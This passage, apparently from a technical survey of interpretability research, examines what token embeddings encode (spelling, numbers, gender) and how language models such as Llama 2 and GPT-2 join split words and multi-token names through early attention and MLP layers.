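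To find out whether the model uses these directions, they changed a token's embedding before inserting it into the prompt. If $p$ is the probe vector for the correct letter, scaled to length 1, the new embedding is

$$e' = e - k\,(e \cdot p)\,p$$

Setting $k = 1$ removes the embedding's component along $p$, and setting $k = 2$ reverses it. GPT-J still gave the right letter for about 94.5% of sampled tokens at $k = 1$, but for only 74.8% at $k = 2$. In 91% of the errors at $k = 2$, it named another letter in the token, most often the second. In the opposite experiment, adding the probe vector for a different letter made the model name that letter in about 94% of 300 trials.

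These changes affected only the input and altered the answer as intended, so GPT-J does use the directions. It must also have other sources for the first letter, since the answer for "contact" stayed correct even at $k = 29$.

The interventions also had to be large. The added vectors had a length of about 0.6, while most embeddings lie about 1.0 from the average embedding. Doubling their length often destroyed the token's meaning, so that GPT-J gave generic definitions such as "a small round object". Adding a large enough vector in any random direction does the same. Moderate additions had a more specific effect. GPT-J got the first letter of "hatred" wrong at $k = 2$, but still defined the word correctly at $k = 10$.

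### Capitals and the gender of names

Word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors, popularized the finding that the difference between two embeddings can represent a relation, such as that between "king" and "queen". A later test, on a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, averaged the differences between the embeddings of capitals and their countries. This average explained 18.58% of the variance for countries left out of the average, compared with 0.25% for a random vector.

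If that percentage is a squared cosine, the average offset has a cosine of about 0.43 with a new country's offset. So the relation is present, but it doesn't account for most of the difference between "France" and "Paris". Only countries and capitals that are single tokens could be included, and the figure doesn't show whether the model uses the offset to answer questions about capitals.

It is less clear whether the embedding of a first name contains its gender. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) examines the vectors that models produced for 470 first names in Wikipedia sentences. The projection of these vectors onto a gender direction correlated strongly with the share of women among Americans with each name. But the vectors were taken after the layers had run, so the gender could have come from an MLP or from the rest of the sentence.

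The newest result, in *It's How You Ask* (2026), does include the embeddings. The paper used probes to predict whether the name signed under a prompt was associated with women or men. Their accuracy was at chance on the embeddings and peaked at 0.717 at layer 5.

This is weak evidence that the layers add the gender, because each probe received an average over all tokens in the prompt, and a single name contributes little to that average. Probes for gender-associated styles of writing were also at chance on the embeddings, although the embeddings identify the words that make up the style. The method therefore seems to miss information that the embeddings contain. A better test would be to train a probe on the embedding rows of single-token names and apply it to other names.

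The same experiments illustrate that a model can represent a property without using it. Changing the signed name had no effect on the models' outputs, even though the probes could partly recover the name's gender from the middle layers.

### Numbers

Llama 3's tokenizer has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so researchers can line up the thousand embeddings in order and look for repeating patterns. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, did this with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the embeddings vary at each frequency $\nu$:

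$$F_{\nu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\, \exp(-2\pi i \nu n)$$

Here $N$ is 1,000. A peak at $\nu = 1/10$ means part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers. Peaks for periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system examined, including GPT-2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, models that aren't transformers, and older word embeddings. The peaks appeared even in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. An embedding table that recorded only frequency would therefore show the same peaks.

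A stricter test is whether a linear probe can read the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. For 10, the remainder is the last digit. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary for this but not sufficient, using embeddings that consist of a single number:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

The second term is the number without its last digit. With $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 all have the value 3, so a probe can easily group them. With $B = 100$, they have the values 3, 103 and 203, and numbers with other last digits lie between them. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches, so its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing. The strength of the period-10 pattern is the same in both cases, because $B$ shifts the average for every last digit equally.

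They then trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text. They scored the probes with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. For the last digit, the transformer reached 85, while an LSTM, an older type of network, stayed at chance despite having a stronger period-10 pattern. For remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, even the transformer's embeddings scored near chance.

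When the researchers replaced the numbers in each training text with a run of numbers from other documents, the last-digit score fell from 85.4 to 28.8. When they drew every number at random according to its overall frequency, the score fell to chance, but the Fourier peaks remained. So the model learns the last digit from the contexts in which numbers occur, and can then read it from the token without any context.

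All the models in these training experiments used the same embedding table for input and output (tied embeddings), so its use in predicting output tokens may have affected the result. But the probes were nearly perfect on existing models of up to 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has untied embeddings.

There is also evidence that models use this structure. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes a probe based on sine waves that recovers a number from its embedding almost perfectly in several models, though not in OLMo 2 32B. Moving imprecise embeddings closer to the wave pattern improved the models' arithmetic.

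### What lasts through the layers

The value of a number remains readable long after the first layer. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained sine-wave probes at every layer of six models. They used numbers in ordinary sentences and tested the probes on different numbers from those used in training. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases, and most of the weaker results were in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one middle layer also worked well on other layers. So the model keeps the value in much the same form across these layers, which Štefánik and colleagues attribute mainly to the residual stream.

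A word's identity is less well preserved across layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) studied 25 models and six languages, using whole sentences as input. At each layer, they trained one probe to recover a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and another to recover its inflection, such as past tense. In English, base-form accuracy started between 0.8 and 1.0 and declined with depth. In Turkish, it fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Inflection accuracy stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer in English, and around 0.8 to 0.9 in Turkish.

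Some of this difference may come from the task, since there are far more base forms than inflections to choose from, and rare words caused many of the errors. Li and Subramani also measured selectivity, using a control task that gave each word form one random label. Selectivity was close to zero for the base form and 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection. They conclude that the early success with base forms comes mostly from surface correlations. However, a vector that identifies the word also lets a probe memorise a random label for it, so we would expect selectivity near zero even if word identity is fully present.

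Later layers can write inflection information again using the sentence, so the steady accuracy for inflection doesn't prove that the embedding's original contribution survives. In the same work's steering test, adding the average difference between "-ing" and "-ed" forms to a word's vector usually changed the inflection that the probe predicted. This is almost guaranteed when a linear probe separates the two groups, and it doesn't show that the model uses the information or would continue the text differently.

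### Shared geometry and steering vectors

If models arrange their token embeddings in similar ways, a direction found in one model might work in another. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared these arrangements within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. For each model, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair in a set of 20,000 tokens, then correlated these values between models. The correlations were high for most pairs of models, but low for Gemma 2.

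The larger Llama 3 models have separate input and output tables, and the correlations were high only for the output tables. The input tables matched better locally, in how each token's embedding relates to its nearest neighbours, than they did overall. Numbers may be an exception to this weaker overall match, since Štefánik and colleagues found that number embeddings match across model families much better than those of a random sample of tokens.

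Lee and colleagues then used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map $A$ from one model's output table to another's. To transfer a steering vector $v$ from the first model to the second, they added a multiple of $Av$ to the second model's internal vectors. Vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 changed behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal in the 8B version, in most cases much as its own vectors did. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) later used the method to transfer a probe vector from a specialised reasoning model to a general one.

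These transfers link the middle layers to the output table. Whatever a researcher adds to the residual stream can reach the final vector, which the model compares with the rows of that table. In a tied model, the same rows are also the input embeddings, so a steering vector close to the row for "wait" could look like a token feature that has lasted through the layers. But steering also works in Llama 3 8B, which is untied, and it doesn't depend on a close overall match between input tables. Directions in the middle layers can therefore correspond to tokens the model is about to write, even when those directions did not come from the tokens it has read.

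## Words split into several tokens

When a tokenizer splits "table" into "ta" and "ble", the model's layers have to produce the word's features at the last piece. Busigin and Pinter used their artificial splits to trace this joining to particular parts of Llama 2-7B. They number layers from 0, so their layer 1 is the model's second layer.

### Canonicity

For each of 8,933 English words, Busigin and Pinter ran the model on a start marker followed by either the whole token or its pieces. They compared the residual stream at the last position in the two runs after layer 30 of 32, and called the cosine similarity canonicity:

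$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(x^{30}_{\text{split}},\; x^{30}_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

A value near 1 means the model is in nearly the same state at "ble" as it would be at "table". The comparison excludes the final layer because that layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

When a split has higher canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token is also more likely to match its prediction after the whole word. The two matched 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity (0.97 on average), but only 24% of the time in the lowest fifth (0.65 on average).

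How well the model handles a split word can depend on where the word is split. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted much the same continuations as after "advanced", such as "technology". After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

### The joining circuit in Llama 2-7B

To separate the work of attention from that of the MLP, Busigin and Pinter paired a split that the model joins well with one that it joins badly. The two splits in a pair have one piece in common:

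| Shared piece | Joined well | Joined badly | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | "po" + "or" (0.91) | "err" + "or" (0.48) | 6,409 |
| First | "fo" + "lder" (0.94) | "fo" + "od" (0.51) | 6,254 |

They copied one component's output at the last position from the successful run into the failed run, then measured how similar the resulting vector was to the one for the successful word as a whole token. If $c$ is that similarity, the patch closes this share of the gap:

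$$\frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

Without a patch, $c$ averaged about 0.95 in the successful runs and 0.43 in the failed ones. The 0.43 comes from comparing "err" + "or" with "poor", a different word, so even unrelated words score far from 0 on this scale.

When the last piece is the same in both runs, they start from the same embedding at that position, so any difference there must come through attention. Patching components before layer 1 had no effect, while patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap. Patching the MLPs had smaller effects, with a peak of 28% at layer 2.

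The attention patch changed the model's predictions too. In the failed runs, the top prediction matched the one for the successful whole word 3.5% of the time. The patch raised this to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for the successful splits. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word had almost no effect.

In pairs with the same first piece, the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap. Both runs contain "fo", so attention writes nearly the same vector in each (average cosine 0.95) and the patch has little to change. The small effect therefore doesn't mean that attention is unimportant. Patching the layer 1 MLP in these pairs closed 53% of the gap.

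Busigin and Pinter conclude that the model joins a word's tokens in two stages. First, attention brings in a signal from the first token, and then the MLP combines it with the last token.

Some of the 53% for the MLP may not come from combining the pieces. "lder" and "od" have different embeddings, so the patch also carries over whatever the MLP computes from "lder" alone. The control with an unrelated word closed 12% of the gap, but that word would usually have a different ending, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. A closer control would take the MLP output from another word that ends in "lder", such as "ho" + "lder". The pairs with a shared last piece are better evidence of combining, because any difference between their MLP outputs must come from the first piece.

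Three heads carry most of the attention signal. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the sum of the separate effects. The effect came from the content that these heads copied from the first piece, and changing where they attended made almost no difference.

The three heads' outputs point only slightly towards the whole word's embedding, with an average cosine of 0.053, so attention doesn't write a finished "table" vector to "ble". The slight alignment is probably not due to chance, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude.

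Attention also moves information between ordinary words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the patch on two-word inputs such as "the cat" and "a cat". Such pairs have no whole-token version, so for this comparison they measured similarity to the final state of the successful or source run. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary word pairs and 50.8% for split words.

This suggests that the layer 1 signal is much more important for joining pieces than for reading adjacent words. However, they selected the split words for a large difference in outcome, and they don't describe selecting the two-word inputs this way. Replacing "the" with "a" also changes the meaning of "cat" very little, so two-word units such as "Star Wars" would be a harder comparison.

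### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces need more layers, but the number of layers grows slowly. Busigin and Pinter compared longer splits that differ only in the first piece, such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". They patched the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, to find the layer where it first held enough information to close 80% of the gap. That was layer 2 for two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six.

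The middle pieces pass information from the first piece toward the end of the word. Busigin and Pinter replaced the vector at a middle position in a successful run with the one from the failed run. The piece at that position is the same in both runs, so any damage at the end of the word must involve information that the position had received from the first piece. Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the position before it.

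Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In five-piece words, this drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately, so the relays can partly compensate for each other.

The two stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but their depth varied with how the model represents position. Rotary encoding, which Llama 2 uses, rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi lowers the score as the distance grows. GPT-2 and some other models learn a separate vector for each position.

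| Position method | Models | Layer that closes 80%, two pieces | Layer that closes 80%, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Learned vectors | 5 | 5–10 | 11–17 |

Size, training data and tokenizer do not divide the models in the same way. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo have the same training data and tokenizer, but GPT-J, which uses rotary position encoding, reaches 80% at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned position vectors, reaches it at layer 5.

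Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative position can select the previous token in one step, while a model with learned position vectors first has to compute which token is adjacent. They haven't tested this explanation. The models also differ in several ways, so a firm answer would require training models that differ only in their position method.

### Predicting which words will fail

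If a model joins a word's tokens in its early layers, an early vector should indicate whether the joining will succeed. Busigin and Pinter trained their probe on the top and bottom fifths of splits by canonicity. At layer 2 of Llama 2-7B, its AUROC (the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure) was 0.94 for words in isolation. A probe trained and tested on words in Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. With shuffled labels, accuracy was at chance.

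Across the twelve models, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 in isolation and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences.

These scores cover only clear successes and failures, because the probe's training and test data left out the middle 60% of splits. The probe may also be partly recognising endings that often fail. Several of the failures that Busigin and Pinter list end in a single letter, such as "show" + "n" and "media" + "n". They put all splits of a word in either the training data or the test data, but the same last piece could still occur in both. The ending can't explain everything, because "or" completes "poor" successfully but not "error". Testing the probe on endings absent from its training data would show how much it depends on the ending.

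### The weights behind the first attention step

Patching shows that information moves from the first piece to the last, but not how a head selects the right piece. Kamoda and colleagues studied this selection in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 without running the model on any text.

They began with the score that determines how strongly a head attends from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$. In GPT-2, the input to the first layer is a token embedding $e$ plus a position vector $p$, which layer normalization divides by its spread $\sigma$. The rest of the normalization is linear, so they folded it into the attention weights:

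$$x_i = \frac{e_i + p_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad s_{ij} = x_i W x_j^{\top} + b\,x_j^{\top}$$

The matrix $W$ compares the two positions, and the vector $b$ scores the earlier position by itself. The model turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax, which ignores anything added equally to every score, so Kamoda and colleagues dropped the terms that don't depend on $j$. Substituting $x_i$ and $x_j$ gives six terms:

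$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^{\top} + p_i W p_j^{\top} + p_i W e_j^{\top} + e_i W p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^{\top} + b\,p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

The first term, $e_i W e_j^{\top}$, measures how strongly one token attracts attention from another, regardless of their positions. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and ranked the whole vocabulary by this term. For "iens", the top tokens in head 7 were "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "tarian", the top token in head 4 was "Liber".

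They then tested whether each head gives high scores to tokens that often come directly before the current one in web text. Head 7 had the highest AUROC at 0.88, followed by head 11 at 0.81. Head 1, which gives higher scores to tokens identical to the current one, had an AUROC of 0.40. The measure counts all common pairs, including pairs of whole words, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a head specialises in word pieces.

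The two terms that contain only position vectors favour nearby tokens. One, $b\,p_j^{\top}$, rises almost steadily towards the current position, and the other, $p_i W p_j^{\top}$, oscillates. Together they make head 7 attend mostly to the last few tokens. Kamoda and colleagues checked this by running the model on real text, and head 7 behaved as expected from the weights. Head 1 instead attended mostly to the current position, because its preference for identical tokens outweighed the position terms.

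The term $b\,e_j^{\top}$ gives token $j$ the same score whatever the current token is. In head 7, its correlation with token frequency was −0.68, so rarer tokens tend to attract more attention. This suggests that the first layer responds to the frequency information in the embeddings. The extra attention to rare tokens may also help the model join split words, as rare tokens are often pieces of words.

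So the weights already favor nearby tokens that form common pairs with the current one. But the analysis covers only where the heads attend, not what they output. Kamoda and colleagues also leave open how the model avoids joining tokens that are already whole words.

Despite this preference, joining may be incomplete after the first layer. In GPT-2 Large and XL, Busigin and Pinter found that patching the vector at the last piece after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. Those models are much larger than the one Kamoda and colleagues studied, so the two results are hard to compare directly. Early heads may also attend to the right piece but write too little for the word to be recognisable yet.

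### Nonwords, typos and the inner lexicon

Kaplan and colleagues argue that models have an inner lexicon, a set of words they recognise that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They first tested whether Llama 2-7B represents real words differently from nonwords. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens from books and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens. Tokens kept their usual position in a word, so "ing" still came at the end.

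At each layer, a classifier labelled the vector at the last piece according to its four nearest neighbours. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13.

To check whether the model was only recognising pieces that often occur together, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on the second-to-last piece of longer words. The pieces up to that point also occur together in real text, but accuracy reached only 61%. The difference therefore seems to depend largely on the word being complete. Many of the real words that the classifier misclassified were rare or complex, such as "Unitarianism". The misclassified nonwords included "nonwith", which resembles a real word.

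They found that the last piece of a misspelled word, like that of an artificially split word, often came to resemble the whole word's embedding. They made the misspellings by swapping, deleting or inserting a character. Swapping two letters in "development", for example, can produce the pieces "de" + "vel" + "p" + "oment". At the best layer, the embedding nearest to the last piece was that of the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases. This match occurred in at least one layer for 66% of misspelled words, compared with 93.2% of correctly spelled words that were artificially split.

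The text before the misspelled word may have helped the model infer it but, as with the artificial splits, the results were only slightly worse without that text.

The whole word becomes readable from the vector later than one might expect from the patching results. In Llama 2-7B, matches with the whole word's embedding became common from about layer 8 and peaked around layer 15, although Busigin and Pinter could close 80% of the gap for two-piece words by layer 2 by patching. Patching shows when the last position has enough information for later layers to complete the word, while the nearest-embedding test requires the vector to already resemble the word's input embedding. Kaplan and colleagues also tested words split into as many as five pieces.

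In one test, the model has to repeat a word from the vector of the word's last token. This failed at every layer for about 23% of words that the tokenizer always splits. Kaplan and colleagues later used the test to select new vocabulary entries. It succeeded for 73% of candidate words from English Wikipedia, 58% from biomedical abstracts and only 16% from Arabic Wikipedia.

Many Arabic words may be missing from Llama 2's inner lexicon. This fits with the model's weaker knowledge of Arabic, but that weakness could also make it worse at repeating an Arabic word whose tokens it has joined correctly.

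Some evidence also suggests that natural multi-token words go through the same first stage as artificial splits. In 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia articles, the second token attended to the first much more strongly in layers 1 and 2 than single-token words attended to the token before them. From layer 3 to layer 17, it attended to the first token less. These average attention weights don't show what the heads copied, but the layers match those Busigin and Pinter found by patching.

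### Does the MLP retrieve the word or compute it?

Kaplan and colleagues propose that after attention has gathered the pieces, the MLPs retrieve the word from their weights. This builds on a view of MLPs as key-value memories. An MLP's output can be written as

$$m(x) = \sum_k a_k(x)\, v_k$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and $v_k$ is the vector that the neuron adds. On this view, a neuron detects a pattern in the input (the key) and adds a stored vector (the value).

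In the misspelling experiment, an MLP output matched the whole word's embedding in at least one layer for 70% of words. The match usually appeared a few layers before the residual stream resembled the word. To test whether these outputs matter, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word. This affected about 5% of layers. The share of words they could identify from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little or no effect.

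The method partly guarantees this result, because outputs were removed for resembling the word's embedding, and the effect was then measured by how closely the residual stream resembled that same embedding. A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. When country names were split into several tokens and the model was asked for the capital, its accuracy was 88%. Accuracy fell to 41% when the MLP outputs that matched the country were removed, and to 74% when random ones were removed.

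So these MLP outputs contribute to the word's meaning. But removing them doesn't show whether the MLP retrieved "eating" or computed it from "eat" and "ing", because either process could add the same vector, and removing that vector would do the same damage.

Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP transforms its input continuously. They multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output at a word's last token by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$, then declined. They say the lack of any threshold or step rules out discrete key-value retrieval.

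The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it changes the MLP's output only after the MLP has finished. Suppose that the MLP is a strict lookup table that returns a stored vector $v$, and that everything else in the stream adds up to $u$. Leaving out the later layers, the similarity to the whole word's vector $w$ is

$$\cos(u + \alpha v,\; w)$$

This changes smoothly with $\alpha$, however the MLP produced $v$. For example, let $u = (1, 0)$, $v = (0, 1)$ and $w = (1, 1)$:

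| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The similarity rises to a peak at $\alpha = 1$ and then declines, as in the experiment, even though $v$ came from a lookup. The real model's later layers also process the sum, but they are continuous functions and preserve this property. The experiment does show that the later layers don't suddenly complete the word once the MLP's contribution passes some level.

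A better test would change the MLP's input. A researcher could keep "or" as the last piece and gradually change the attention output from the one for "err" to the one for "po":

$$a(\lambda) = (1 - \lambda)\,a_{\text{err}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{po}}$$

If the MLP retrieves words discretely, its output should stay nearly constant over part of this range and then change abruptly, whereas the output should change steadily if the MLP composes words continuously. The difference would still be one of degree, since the MLPs in Llama 2 have no true on-off switches.

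The two positions are also closer than the argument suggests, because a smooth response is compatible with the "soft" lexicon that Kaplan and colleagues describe. In their account, the model combines several vectors to represent a word and may retrieve the word in more than one layer, unlike a key-value dictionary.

A model that stored only exact token sequences should fail on artificial splits and misspellings, because it has rarely or never encountered those sequences. The high success rate for artificial splits counts against this. However, the whole word has its own token in these experiments, so the model may be mapping unfamiliar pieces to a word it has already learned. For words without their own token, the failures on rare and Arabic words fit better with the idea that the model must have learned the word.

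In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) tested a simple form of composition, in which a word's vector is the sum of its pieces' vectors. They used 3,432 English words that have their own token and can also be split into two tokens, such as "li" + "mit". They ran each piece and each whole word through the model separately, added the pieces' vectors, and fitted a linear map from the sums to the whole-word vectors. They then checked, for words not used to fit the map, whether the whole-word vector nearest to the mapped sum was the right one.

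The six models fell into three groups. In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, the sums matched the whole words well in nearly all layers. In Falcon and Qwen2.5, they matched well at first but not in the later layers. In Llama 3 and 3.1, the match was moderate for the embeddings and disappeared almost immediately afterwards. Peng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may combine pieces non-linearly or rely more on memorised words.

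The Llama models also showed a strong match in their middle layers when the two pieces went through the model together. But by then the last piece's vector may already represent the whole word, so a sum that includes it could match even if the model never added the pieces' vectors.

The matches at the embedding layer may partly reflect spelling, because embeddings contain information about a token's letters. The sum of the embeddings for "li" and "mit" could match "limit" through its letters even if the sum carries little of the word's meaning. The sums matched better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for words without them, such as "limit". Composition may therefore play a larger role when the parts contribute to the word's meaning, but this comparison can't rule out spelling either.

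### Turning joined pieces into new tokens

Joined vectors also have a practical use. Tokenizers often split text in languages with non-Latin scripts into many small pieces, which makes models slower and more expensive to use in those languages. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found that the tokenizer of the open model Qwen3 splits a text in Odia, an Indian language, into almost ten times as many tokens as the same text in English, although the two versions have a similar number of characters.

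Adding new tokens reduces this overhead, but each one needs an embedding. The method of Kaplan and colleagues adds a word if the model can repeat it from the joined vector, and derives the word's embedding from that vector. Mehta and colleagues extended this method to parts of words, because a small collection of text contains only a limited number of whole words.

Mehta and colleagues found that models often represent the beginning of a word before the whole word. For "Layla", split into "L" + "ay" + "la", the model could repeat "Lay" from the vector at "ay" after the first layer, but it could repeat "Layla" only from the vector at "la" after the fifth layer. They conclude that the inner lexicon is compositional, with parts of words serving as intermediate steps.

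The order alone doesn't establish this. At "ay", the model has no access to the following "la", so it has to process "L" + "ay" as if the word might end there. Joining two pieces also takes fewer layers than joining three. The model could therefore form "Lay" and "Layla" independently. The relay experiments are better evidence that middle pieces contribute to the final word, but they don't show that a middle piece passes on a joined form such as "Lay".

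The new method, FragMend, added two to three times as many tokens as the whole-word method when both used 1,000 text sequences. For Burmese, it reduced text length by up to three times as much. In many languages with non-Latin scripts, accuracy on a reading test and a topic classification test was only slightly lower than with the whole-word method.

A part such as "the" can occur in several words, including "they" and "either", and has a different vector in each. Mehta and colleagues compared averaging these vectors with using only the vector from the word where the part became readable at the earliest layer. In the simplest version of the method, the single vector gave better reading scores in Gujarati (55.0 against 50.1) and Odia (49.0 against 44.7), but made no difference in Amharic. In the final version, which excludes very short parts and prefers vectors from whole words, the advantage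 shrank to one or two points, and averaging was slightly better in Burmese.

Mehta and colleagues also compared embeddings from joined vectors with simple averages of the pieces' embeddings. Joined vectors did better for most languages with non-Latin scripts, but averages did best for languages in the Latin alphabet. The Latin-alphabet result appears to conflict with that of Kaplan and colleagues, whose averages performed clearly worse in English. But Kaplan and colleagues trained only a shared correction for all new entries, while Mehta and colleagues trained the embeddings themselves, which may have removed the averages' disadvantage.

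Joined vectors also worked poorly for languages the model doesn't officially support, which fits with the low success rate for Arabic in Llama 2. This suggests that joined vectors are useful only in languages the model processes reasonably well.

### What a match means for features

If the vector at "ble" were identical to the one at "table", every feature would have the same value in both, and a probe for furniture trained on whole words would also work on the split word. In practice the vectors are only similar. Canonicity is a cosine between whole vectors, so it can be high even when one feature differs. A researcher studying the furniture feature should therefore compare its value at "table" and at "ble".

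The comparison also needs to cover several layers, because Busigin and Pinter define canonicity near the end of the model. An MLP might add a "furniture" feature to the single token "table" in the first layer, while the same feature appears at "ble" only several layers later. A probe on an early layer would miss it in the split word. The feature may also be absent from "ta", so averaging a probe's readings over all the pieces can weaken the measured signal.

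Even a perfect match at the last piece wouldn't make the two texts equivalent for the rest of the model, because later tokens can still attend to "ta", which doesn't exist in the whole-word version.

These results are less certain to apply to words that the tokenizer always splits, such as rare words, technical terms and many names. These words have no whole-token vector, so Busigin and Pinter couldn't calculate their canonicity and excluded them. The model is also trained on "Liber" + "tarian" whenever "Libertarian" occurs in that form, but "table" is normally one token, so the model gets little training on "ta" + "ble". It could therefore have memorised the natural sequence while handling the artificial one by a more general process.

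The attention patterns and the repetition test indicate that models often join the tokens of natural multi-token words too, but neither shows that the same heads and MLPs join them. A researcher could test this by repeating the patching experiments and checking whether the model can repeat or define the word. They could also compare the joined vector with the vocabulary entry that Kaplan and colleagues create for such a word, but some similarity would be guaranteed because that entry is derived from the joined vector itself.

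## Names made of several tokens

Unlike the pieces of a split word, each token in a name such as "Michael Jordan" is already a name shared with many other people. The whole name has no single token to compare against, so researchers test whether the vector at the last token contains facts about the person. One such fact is that Michael Jordan played basketball, which can't be determined from "Michael" or "Jordan" alone.

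### Looking up an athlete's sport

In their *Fact Finding* sequence, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. Each prompt began with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by the same sentence about another athlete with the sport left out. The athletes played baseball, basketball or American football, and the team kept only those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Some of its correct answers may still have been lucky guesses.

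The team replaced parts of the model with simpler calculations and checked whether it still recalled the sport. They concluded that attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the name's tokens at its last token and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then look up the sport. Later attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

To measure at which layer the sport becomes readable, they built a probe from the model's own weights, combining what the layer 16 head copies with the output vectors for "baseball", "basketball" and "football". The probe identified the sport from the final token of the name about 90% of the time by layer 6. Its accuracy levelled off around layer 8 and was 98% at layer 16.

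The Tiger Woods example could have prompted the model to look up a sport, so the team ran the model on just a start marker and the athlete's name. The probe's accuracy fell only a little. They also replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with averages, and the probe was still right 85% of the time at layer 6, and up to 94% when they included more MLPs. Removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 made accuracy collapse, as we would expect if those layers combine the name's tokens.

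The team also reports that putting "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" didn't substantially change the vector in the early layers, but gives no figures. Together with the name-only runs, this suggests the model looks up the sport whenever it processes the name.

For names of two tokens, they could reduce the first stage to a sum:

$$x = E_{\text{first}}(t_1) + E_{\text{last}}(t_2) + b$$

$E_{\text{first}}$ and $E_{\text{last}}$ are lookup tables with an entry for every token, and $b$ is a constant that comes from the start marker. Two tables are necessary because a token like "Duncan" can be a first name or a surname. With this sum as their input, the five MLPs still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of two-token names.

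Part of the answer can come from the surname alone, since the embedding of the last token often contains some information about the sport. The reading at "Jordan" can therefore include a token-default part, and the lookup adds the part that depends on the full name.

### What the neurons do

The five MLPs can't just add up evidence from the first name and the surname. If the basketball reading $f$ were linear in the two names, it would have to satisfy

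$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. If a model computed a basketball score by adding separate contributions from the first name and the surname, "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" would score just as high on average. To avoid this, the MLPs need to respond to the combination of first name and surname.

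Google DeepMind's team found several results that contradict the simplest mechanism, in which individual neurons detect a full name in one step and add all the facts about that person. Cutting the connections between the five MLPs lowered performance, which suggests that later MLPs build on earlier ones. The neurons that mattered also differed from fact to fact. When the team removed one neuron at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympics.

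They also measured how far a neuron's response to a full name exceeds what its responses to the separate names would predict. For the neurons with a direct effect on the sport, typically only about 23% of this excess arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers had partly combined the names.

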